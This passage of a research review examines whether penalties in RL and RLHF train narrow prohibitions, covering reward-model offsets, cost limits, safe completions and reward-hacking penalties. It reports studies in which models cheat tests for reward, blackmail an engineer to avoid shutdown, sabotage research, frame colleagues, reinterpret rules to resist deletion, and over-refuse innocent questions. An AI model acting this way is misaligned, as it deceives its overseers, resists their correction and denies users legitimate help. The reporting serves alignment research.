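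Their stated reason is that too much negative pressure can make entropy grow out of control. They compared training with and without the grader. Without it, attempts kept getting longer and progress became hard to sustain. But the grader changed both the quality and the balance of the feedback, so the comparison can't show how much the balance contributed.

### Imitating wrong solutions

Some research on "negative samples" trains models to imitate them instead of penalizing them. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate worked solutions with wrong final answers, which makes the models more likely to produce those solutions. Models that imitated only wrong mathematics solutions did about as well in mathematics as models that imitated only right ones, and scored 12 points higher on average on tests of general reasoning.

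The model learned to reproduce the good reasoning that many wrong solutions contain, so this result isn't evidence about penalties. Some of the solutions may hardly have been wrong. When Tian and colleagues had another model classify the errors, it put 2,599 of 3,660 mathematics solutions under "evaluation system" and only 249 under calculation, knowledge or logic.

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to make wrong answers less likely, but always paired each wrong answer with a right one. They trained a separate model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, then used these as the rejected half of each pair in direct preference optimization. This beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three models they tested, while using less carefully chosen wrong answers did not.

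The pairing probably explains the apparent conflict with Lin and colleagues, who found a danger in penalizing answers that resemble a right one. When training raises the probability of one solution and lowers that of a very similar one, the effects on their shared steps largely cancel, and the update concentrates on the step where they differ. A penalty without a paired reward also lowers the probability of the shared steps.

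### Held-out problems and stimulus-response rules

Zhu and colleagues found that training only on failures improved their models' scores on problems not used in training. Learning to avoid particular answers, such as 6 to one question about apples, wouldn't have raised those scores, so the penalties must have changed something more general.

The models may still not have learned what makes an answer good, because much of the gain could come from one broad habit, which is to keep working when they would once have stopped. Tang and colleagues found that failure-only training makes answers longer, and the Qwen3-4B model that Zhu and colleagues trained ended up about as accurate as it already was in its long-reasoning mode. Working for longer should help on many kinds of problem. The habit could be a stimulus-response policy even in the narrow sense, with an unfinished solution as the cue and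 another line of working as the response.

None of these studies includes a devaluation test. A trainer could, for example, penalize a model whenever it leaves a fraction unsimplified, then tell it that the next reader doesn't mind unsimplified fractions, and see whether it still simplifies them. As with the kitchen robot, the model should also be tested before it receives any penalties.

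## What changes when a reward model or RLHF relies on penalties

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check whether advice is sensible or a story is good, so developers usually score those with a reward model. Many of the scores are negative, but that alone doesn't make the training penalty-only, because the standard way of fitting a reward model doesn't determine where zero falls on its scale.

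### Why the scores have no fixed zero

To collect judgements, a developer has the language model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The usual assumption about these choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that the person prefers answer 1 as

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

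If a reward model scores two answers −1 and −3, it predicts an 88% chance that the first will be preferred. The chance is the same if the scores are 3 and 1, because only the difference counts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy in RLHF, even if the constant differs between prompts. Developers often pick the constant that makes the average score zero.

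*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model trained partly on 160,800 comparisons released by Anthropic. The model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, and in most comparisons both answers scored around −1. In 74% of comparisons, the model still gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. Training can make an answer with a negative score more likely, as with the kitchen robot's detour.

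### Reading the reward off a policy

RLHF traditionally includes a tether: training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL distance between the language model and its reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, calls this a "reward-tilted reference", because it multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. A constant added to every score multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, and Z(x) cancels it.

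The earlier multiple-choice question shows the effect. The table gives the best policy for three ways of scoring the answers, with β = 1.

| Answer | Reference model | A scores −1, the rest 0 | A scores 0, the rest +1 | B scores +1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

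Penalizing A has the same result as rewarding everything except A, but rewarding only B has a different result because it singles out B instead of A.

Rafailov and colleagues also turned the formula round:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so anyone who has both models can work out the reward up to a constant. In the example, the logarithm is −0.62 for A and +0.38 for the other answers, so A must have scored one point less than the rest. But no one can tell from the probabilities whether the trainer penalized A or praised the others.

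This holds only if training has reached the best policy and a tether keeps the model near its starting point. Many recent recipes have no tether, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, which Lambert lists as examples. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so the policy shows which answer scored highest but not by how much. Models trained without a tether can still stay fairly close to where they started. Lambert describes an experiment that traced this to learning from the model's own answers and found that lowering the probability of bad answers made no noticeable difference.

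### Does a policy then contain values?

The inversion makes the distinction between an agent that stores a policy and one that stores values less clear, because a policy's probabilities can also contain a ranking of the actions. In the hall with two doors, the agent with the policy table went right 99 times in 100. If that agent had started with even odds and trained with a KL coefficient of β = 1, its probabilities would imply that going right scored 4.6 points more than going left.

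Yet this agent failed the devaluation test. An observer can calculate a value from a policy even if the agent never uses that value to predict anything.

The two ways of storing a reward also generalize differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models and comparisons. One kind had a separate output that calculated a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. The other calculated its score from the policy, using the logarithm above.

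A small experiment compared a model that scores answers with a separate output to one whose score is based on the policy. The preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, and both models learned to rank them perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the separate output still ranked every pair correctly, but the policy-based score was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Making one wording more likely in training can take probability from other wordings that would fit in the same place, including those that mean the same thing.

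A score that depends on exact wording looks a lot like a stimulus-response rule tied to its cue. But the separate output didn't always generalize better than the policy-based score. After training on general chat, the separate output correctly ranked 62% of comparisons in mathematics and programming, compared with 72% for the policy-based score. Since both learned from identical feedback, the differences support the view that the learning system matters more than whether the feedback is positive or negative.

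Razin and colleagues also found that a policy can be used to identify correct answers that it can't generate. They trained a model to prefer routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. A score computed from its policy picked the correct route in 99% of new pairs, yet the model couldn't produce any correct routes. The score can identify a correct answer if training has made that answer more likely than it was at the start. If its probability was one in a billion, a thousandfold increase is enough for the score to identify it, but the model would still almost never generate it.

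### When people judge by regret

In the Bradley-Terry formula, r can stand for anything that guides people's choices. Developers usually assume it is the reward earned in the behaviour people are shown, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that it is often something else.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and a person compares two clips of the robot. In one, it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, but most people would surely prefer the first. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. In earlier work that Knox and colleagues cite, regret explained a set of real human preferences better than the reward within each clip did.

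If people judge by regret, the reward model learns to approximate each action's advantage under the optimal policy. It is then in effect a table of penalties like the corridor robot's, with zero for the best action, so an agent can act perfectly without looking ahead.

Developers have commonly trained chatbots on each reply as if the conversation ended there. This should make a model neglect later turns, but the method works well, possibly because raters consider those turns when they prefer, for example, a clarifying question to a hasty answer. The language model can copy that preference without planning ahead, so even a stimulus-response policy could handle a long conversation well.

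This is only an interpretation. Knox and colleagues' experiments used artificial preferences in small grid worlds, and a rater who sees one exchange has to guess how the conversation would have continued.

Adding up the penalties over time as ordinary rewards does no harm if they are exact. But comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score, so the best action may score slightly above or below zero. A score above zero acts like the per-step bonus in the corridor and may keep the robot going in circles forever, while a score below zero acts like the per-step penalty and may send it towards an ending, even a bad one. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips in which the robot had already finished and was collecting zero reward, which pulled the best scores towards zero. An agent that chose the highest-scoring action in each situation avoided the problem and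 did better than agents that used the scores for further reinforcement learning.

Chatbots could run into the same difficulty. Adding a different constant to the score for each prompt is harmless as long as training treats each reply separately. If a developer adds up the scores over a conversation, a model could raise its total by steering the user towards questions with a high constant.

### Deductions, cost limits and harm labels

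RLHF relies more heavily on penalties when developers single out bad answers and give little guidance about the rest. The simplest method is to deduct a fixed amount from the reward model's score whenever an answer breaks a rule. If the deduction is too small, the trained model will still break the rule when doing so raises its score by more than the deduction. If it is too large, the model may also stop useful behaviour that risks breaking the rule.

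A separate cost model offers a way to adjust the deduction automatically. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, treats safety as a cost with a limit. Methods of this kind generally maximize

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit),

and raise λ while the average cost is above the limit, then lower it again when the cost is below. Suppose a reckless answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and a cautious one a reward of 2 and no cost. Leaving out the limit, which affects both equally, the reckless answer leads by 3.5 to 2 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 2, it trails by −1 to 2. Once the model is cautious enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

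The zero point matters when a model's cost has to stay under a limit, because adding 1 to every cost could push the model over it. Comparisons between answers can't establish that zero point, so people also have to judge whether individual answers are acceptable.

The choice of data can also introduce penalties. If raters pick the less harmful of two answers, a refusal will nearly always win. Before training on Anthropic's comparisons, the reward model that Revel and colleagues studied scored harmless text 0.85 points below harmful text, other things being equal. After training, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher and had also learned to favour refusals.

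The reward model may also favour refusing innocent questions unless the data includes enough comparisons in which a helpful answer beats a refusal. A small bias towards refusal can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model refuses an innocent question 1% of the time, and the reward model scores a refusal one point above a good answer. With β = 0.2, the best policy refuses 60% of the time. The resulting assistant is evasive and avoids a subject altogether when it might give a bad answer.

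This kind of training still isn't penalty-only, since every comparison has a winner. The model learns to refuse when a certain subject comes up. That could easily be a stimulus-response rule, but training would have rewarded it.

### When penalties pile up

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, describe a case where penalties seem to have backfired. They trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. A post typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8 points for resembling successful earlier posts. It lost points for faults such as copying the prompt or repeating phrases, and could be penalized for several at once. The model began to echo its prompts, and later the training instructions.

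The paper's figures conflict. In one passage, deductions totalling up to 0.85 caused the trouble. Elsewhere, the harmful total is 2.8, and 0.85 is the total after the researchers reduced the deductions. The second version is more plausible, because they report cutting the deductions by 60–75%, and going from 2.8 to 0.85 is a 70% cut. The individual deductions they list add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, so these are probably the reduced ones. The reduced total still breaks their own rule that deductions should add up to no more than half of a typical reward, or at most 0.4.

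Krishnan and Evans conclude that the model learned to avoid penalties instead of maximizing reward, but avoiding penalties can be the best way to maximize reward. Suppose a dull post reliably earns 0.1, while an original post earns 0.6 but has a one in four chance of incurring every deduction at once. If the deductions total 2.8, the original post averages −0.1, so the dull post is the better choice. If they total 0.85, the original post averages 0.39 and is the better choice. Adding 3 to every score would make all the scores positive, but the difference between the two posts' averages would stay the same.

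Before the researchers added some of the deductions, the model also had a problem with repetition. After about 100 training steps, all eight of its posts about an article were identical, each giving the title and a link. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model settled on this because repetition was safe: identical posts produce no update. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm had nothing to learn from once all the scores were the same, as expected from Razin and colleagues' work on vanishing gradients.

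The case is only suggestive. The researchers also reworded the instructions to stop the model copying them, and they didn't test this separately from the smaller deductions. A larger model might have found a way to write original posts while avoiding the deductions.

### Adding penalties as exploits appear

Penalties worked much better in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). The paper addresses reward hacking, in which a language model learns to raise its score by exploiting quirks of the reward model while its answers get worse.

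Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty to a list each time. A third model checks every answer against the list, and the training reward is

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty comes off the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

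The algorithm compares each answer with the average of 16 answers to the same prompt, so a penalty can also reward the answers that avoid it. If 15 of the 16 trigger a penalty and all are otherwise equally good, those 15 each score only −0.03, while the other scores +0.47. If all 16 trigger it, the penalty has no effect.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply as a counsellor and, separately, to write stories. They measured quality with outside benchmarks.

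| Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score late in training | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The penalties slightly lowered the reward model's scores but raised the quality of the answers. Without them, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

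In the run with penalties, replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had in the run without penalties, until the list of penalties explicitly covered them. At least in this case, penalizing other bad habits did not teach the model to avoid formulaic openings in general, which fits Turner's view that prohibitions stay local.

The researchers also tried to fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons in which an answer without the known habits beat one with them. The new reward model was no harder to exploit, and the language model mostly learned different exploits. This resembles Turner's worry that an agent with other aims will find a way around any particular rule. A fixed list of prohibitions probably wouldn't have worked for long. The method succeeded because the list kept growing and the reward model still gave the language model a target.

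### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its safety training in 2025 to give its models more to aim for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either help fully or refuse. The phrasing of a request could affect how its o3 model responded. In two versions of a question asking for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 gave detailed specifications when the question read like an engineering problem but refused when the user asked more bluntly how to light the material.

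This resembles a stimulus-response rule but isn't strictly one, because o3 reasoned about the request and OpenAI's policy before refusing. It wrongly based its decision on what the request implied about the user rather than on what its answer would make possible.

The new method scores the answer instead. One reward model rates its safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

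r = h × s.

The helpfulness score also covers indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. The ratings in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
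| General guidance without dangerous details | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Yuan and colleagues say that the method penalizes unsafe answers, but it does so by withholding reward, never by giving a negative score. The important change is that safe answers no longer all count as equally good. A bare refusal now scores poorly, so training rewards the model for finding the most useful safe answer. Multiplication also limits safety penalties, which can reduce an answer's reward to zero but can't accumulate below it as deductions can.

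To test the new method, OpenAI used it to train one model, trained a similar model to refuse instead, and tried both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. On malicious requests, it was about as safe overall, and its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. In a separate test, human reviewers judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They rated it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

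When the new models failed, they usually did less harm. Among unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's posed moderate or high risk, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the new method, but the two models also differ in many other ways. Even the controlled comparison can't show how much the reward formula contributed, because the method also changed the examples that the models imitated before reinforcement learning.

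*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives. Its own approach keeps the refusal but makes the rest of the response more constructive.

### Does RLHF install a wholly negative value system?

A broader, informal criticism is that RLHF aimed at preventing offensive or dangerous responses gives a model a second value system that is entirely negative. In this account, the model first learns from ordinary text what makes a good response, then acquires aversions strong enough to override everything else and falls back on responses that nobody especially wants. The critic compares this to fear or pain in people and worries about the model's welfare, in case it is conscious.

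This is partly right. In the tethered formula with β = 1, if an answer scores 10 points below the alternatives, its probability relative to theirs falls by a factor of about 22,000. A penalty of that size can override almost any earlier tendency. The description of the fallback also fits a model that has learned to give bare refusals.

One reply is that RLHF also makes preferred responses more likely, and can strengthen abilities such as writing correct code or following complicated instructions. The formula supports this, since any probability taken from one answer goes to others. If we calculate the rewards from the trained policy without the unknown constant, some will be positive and some negative, whatever feedback the trainer gave.

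When a penalty on response A makes response B more likely, the model hasn't necessarily acquired a positive aim. It may be no more inclined than before to seek out what makes B good. Safe-completion training at least gives the model feedback on what makes a safe answer good, because it rewards some safe answers more than others.

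## How far penalised behaviour carries over to new situations

A language model can behave well in conversation and badly when it works on its own with software tools. If penalties teach only prohibitions tied to particular situations, as Turner thinks, we should expect gaps like this. But developers have done much of their safety training in conversations, so the narrow range of training situations could explain the gap just as well.

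### Safety training that works only in chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with tests that a model could cheat, and the training rewarded the cheating. The models then began to misbehave in tasks unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, the models behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools. Adding agentic prompts to the RLHF largely removed this gap.

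RLHF rewards behaviour as well as penalising it, so penalties alone can't explain why the models kept misbehaving as agents. A wider range of prompts was enough to improve them.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a similar problem. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the name.

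The researchers then broadened the training without changing the users' messages. They took chats in which a user makes a harmful request and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were no help with the request. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these chats improved behaviour in the agentic tests slightly but significantly faster than training on the plain chats did. This is fairly direct evidence that the breadth of training matters, although the new instructions also made some of the requests harder to judge.

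### Cue-bound behaviour without any penalties

Training by imitation can tie behaviour to a cue too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o to reproduce recipes. One in five was for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. When the researchers asked how to do so in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. When they told it they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

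In another experiment, researchers trained models to imitate insecure code and then up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat replies. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they gave misaligned answers again when a prompt resembled the programming tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar pattern after RLHF, but this experiment used no rewards or penalties.

Cue-bound behaviour can therefore arise without penalties, though penalties might still make it more likely. We cannot tell from these experiments, because none compares penalties with another kind of feedback across the same situations.

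Narrow training doesn't always produce narrow behaviour, either. Models trained to imitate only insecure code also misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Adding harmless chats to the training data mostly confines the misbehaviour to prompts that resemble the insecure-code examples. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the instructions asked for answers formatted like code.

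Contrast in the training data probably explains this. A model trained on both bad code and good chat can learn which behaviour belongs where, but if it is trained only on bad code, nothing pushes it to restrict the bad behaviour to coding tasks. The same could happen with penalties. Suppose a trainer penalises the kitchen robot for reaching across the burner in one kitchen but ignores it in another, where the short cut saves two steps. Training would then favour learning to tell the kitchens apart. Rewarding the detour in the first kitchen and ignoring it in the second would teach the robot the same distinction.

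### Rewarded cheating spreads unevenly

A replication of the first part of MacDiarmid and colleagues' work shows that rewards don't reliably produce broad behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four openly available models on programming problems with loopholes in the tests. The models received most of their reward for passing the tests, honestly or not. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but the models usually learned to cheat anyway.

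In another version, the models read invented documents about the loopholes before training. The two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, learned to cheat, and their average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests ended up between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of this came from a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where the rate was between 15% and 65%, compared with 2.1% to 3.5% on a set of open questions. For the smaller model, the overall increase over a comparison run without loopholes wasn't clearly significant.

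So a rewarded behaviour can carry over strongly to one new situation and hardly at all to another. The replication stopped before the RLHF stage, so it is not evidence for or against the finding about chat and agentic prompts. But it suggests that the breadth of the original misbehaviour depended on Anthropic's models or training methods.

### Examples of good behaviour can be narrow too

In their main experiments, Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios designed to elicit each behaviour. They then trained copies of the model to imitate different sets of good examples.

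| Examples the model imitated | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

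Every example in the second row showed the model doing the right thing in a situation much like the test, but the rate fell by only seven points. The advice in the last row was much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet this set did as well as one 28 times larger, and the model trained on it also scored best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

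Some of the benefit may have come from better writing in general. Claude rewrote each draft of the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. The rate was 19% without that step, but a rewrite can improve an answer in many ways besides adding reasons.

The weak result in the second row came from a positive training signal, since the model learned to produce the examples, but the examples amounted to "don't take the bait". If that lesson doesn't carry over to new situations, the cause may be what the training teaches rather than whether the feedback is positive or negative. A trainer can teach a prohibition through praise or imitation as easily as through penalties, so Turner's argument could be right about prohibitions and still not apply to negative feedback as such.

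Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost stopped blackmailing people, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one in the table.

### What explanations add

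Explanations can change how a behaviour generalises even if the examples of that behaviour stay the same. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues with two copies of a model. One copy was first given documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other was given documents that explained them by affordability. Both copies then learned the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

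Li and colleagues also gave models documents explaining their intended values before any examples of good behaviour. In scenarios where an agent learns it is about to be shut down, the rate of harmful actions fell from 54% to 7% for one Qwen model and from 68% to 5% for another. Models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them. For instance, a model might argue that its own deletion was the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. This closely resembles how Turner expects an agent to get round a prohibition, but these models had learned their rules from documents and examples.

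Teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour may not protect that behaviour from later training that works against it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents to teach some models bare rules and others the same rules with reasons. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules, the two groups differed little. More generally, according to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), some researchers have found that the effect of such documents persists through reinforcement learning, while others have found that it tends to disappear when models learn to reason at length.

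### Rewarding traits instead of particular acts

The experiments with the broadest results so far used reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote conversations to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, across twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer and its own list of faults to avoid, so the feedback counted both good and bad features. For a question about a medical trial that the model couldn't verify, the criteria included withdrawing the claim clearly and not inventing citations.

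These conversations made up only 5% of the training data. A comparison model was trained for as long on OpenAI's standard mixture alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and usefulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

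In a narrower version, the added conversations were only about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On a test with programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A narrow range of topics therefore doesn't necessarily produce a policy that applies only to those topics.

A control experiment used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits produced significant improvements on seven. A wide range of situations was therefore not enough unless the feedback also picked out something they had in common, such as honesty about what the model didn't know.

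This slightly complicates the kitchen comparison from the start of the report. A robot that practises in fifty kitchens may still learn only about red rings if every burner has one. A robot in a single kitchen with several kinds of hot surface might learn about heat. What each robot learns depends on whether a narrower rule would earn the same score.

Part of the improvement in OpenAI's study might have come from the trained model being more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Instructions that pushed the models towards bad medical advice also affected it less, lowering its average score from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

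Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that many of their tests may depend on the same tendency towards honesty. If so, the behaviour carried over to new tasks because they called for the same trait, which would still be the kind of generalisation Turner hopes for from positive aims. The researchers didn't test whether deductions for dishonesty alone would have had the same effect, because they never separated the list of faults from the list of good features.

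### Which cues small agents follow

Pretrained language models already connect ideas such as honesty and cheating, which makes it hard to tell what further training has added. Brown and Young (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training small networks from scratch. Each agent learned to find an object, such as a red cross, in mazes that changed every time. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while each step that did not reach it gave a penalty of 0.1. All the experiments therefore used both rewards and penalties.

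Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs in 100 mazes each. The agents had not been trained to choose between, for example, a blue cross and a red ring. Their choices were still consistent enough that a single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted which object an agent reached first more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

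Shape usually guided the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The researchers summarised these tendencies in a table of similarities between features, M, which they fitted to the agents' choices. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on an object with features g, their model predicts that another object with features x will have the value

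v(x) = (1/τ) · (x · Mg) / (g · Mg),

where τ is a fitted constant, about 0.7, that limits how strongly the agent comes to value its goal. In words: an object inherits value in proportion to its similarity to the training goal. The fitted numbers give these predictions for an agent trained on red crosses.

| Object | What it shares with a red cross | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Shape and colour | 1.43 |
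| Blue cross | Shape | 0.90 |
| Red ring | Colour | 0.35 |
| Blue ring | Nothing | −0.18 |

With these values, the agent should pick the blue cross about 63% of the time when it reaches either a blue cross or a red ring.

The same account can also apply to negative feedback. If an agent were trained to avoid red crosses, the same update with the opposite sign would also lower the value of blue crosses, and would lower it more than the value of red rings. This fits Norbury and colleagues' finding that people's avoidance of one shape spreads to similar shapes. But Brown and Young didn't train any agents to avoid an object, so this is only a prediction for their networks.

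Earlier training also affected what agents learned later. Some agents were trained to seek one object and then another, and they kept valuing features of the first object even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent that already sought red things learned less about the shape of its next red goal. Similarly, a robot that already avoids anything red may learn little about heat from a burn on a glowing stove ring, because avoiding red is almost enough to keep it away from the ring.

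These agents kept pursuing a rewarded goal in new mazes, but they may just have been attracted to certain shapes. A rule such as "move towards crosses" would produce consistent choices even if the agent never estimated the value of reaching a cross. The results also come from one kind of network, with a single training run for each agent.

### Changing only the sign

To isolate the effect of the scores' sign, an experimenter has to keep the task, the situations and the differences between the scores the same. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) did this in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, using agents that defend a simulated computer network against an attacker that tries to take over one machine after another. At each of 100 steps, the defender can scan the network or restore a machine, and in a second version it can also place a decoy.

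One group of agents received a reward of 1 at every step when no machine was compromised and 0 otherwise. For another group, the researchers subtracted 1 from each reward, so they received 0 when the network was safe and −1 when it wasn't. The defender couldn't end the episode early, so the subtraction didn't change the best policy. The researchers made a similar pair from rewards based on the number of machines, and also tried a penalty that applied only when the attacker had taken the whole network.

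The table shows the average number of compromised machines in a network of ten, for the version without decoys. Lower is better, and each figure is the average of 25 training runs.

| Score at each step | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Order varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every machine is safe, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 3.91 | 1.35 |
| 0 if every machine is safe, otherwise −1 | 0.90 | 2.61 | 1.35 |
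| 1 for each safe machine | 1.49 | 1.25 | 6.43 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 1.57 | 1.76 | 6.85 |
| −1 if every machine is compromised, otherwise 0 | 6.15 | 6.10 | 8.35 |

The agents in the second row received only penalties and did at least as well as the rewarded ones, so penalty-only feedback can't by itself explain the large gap between the first and last rows. The penalty in the last row worked badly because it gave the same score to a network with one compromised machine and a network with nine.

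The remaining differences don't consistently favour reward or penalty. With a fixed order of moves, including the version with decoys, agents found the best policy in 85 of 100 runs with the all-or-nothing reward and in 95 with the matching penalty. When the score counted machines, they found it in 59 runs with the reward and 38 with the penalty.

Bates and colleagues then tried five versions of the all-or-nothing score, each shifted by a different constant, and at first the shift made a large difference. They traced this to the software, which updated the policy and the value estimates together and limited the size of the combined update. Subtracting 1 from every score moved the value of the worst situation from 0 to −12.5, far from where the estimates started. Correcting the estimates used up most of the limit and left little room to improve the policy.

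Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers gave the policy and the value estimates separate networks and limits, and adjusted some other settings. In the hardest scenario, with decoys and a varying order of moves, the attacker held an average of 2.69 machines against agents that received 1 or 0, 2.67 against agents that received 0 or −1, and 4.98 against agents that received −0.5 or −1.5. The last two versions were both penalty-only, so the size of the shift in rewards explains the worse result better than its sign does.

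This study tested penalty-only feedback directly, and agents trained with penalties scored about as well as agents trained with rewards. But the researchers tested each agent only on the network it had trained on, so two agents with equal scores could still behave differently on a new one.

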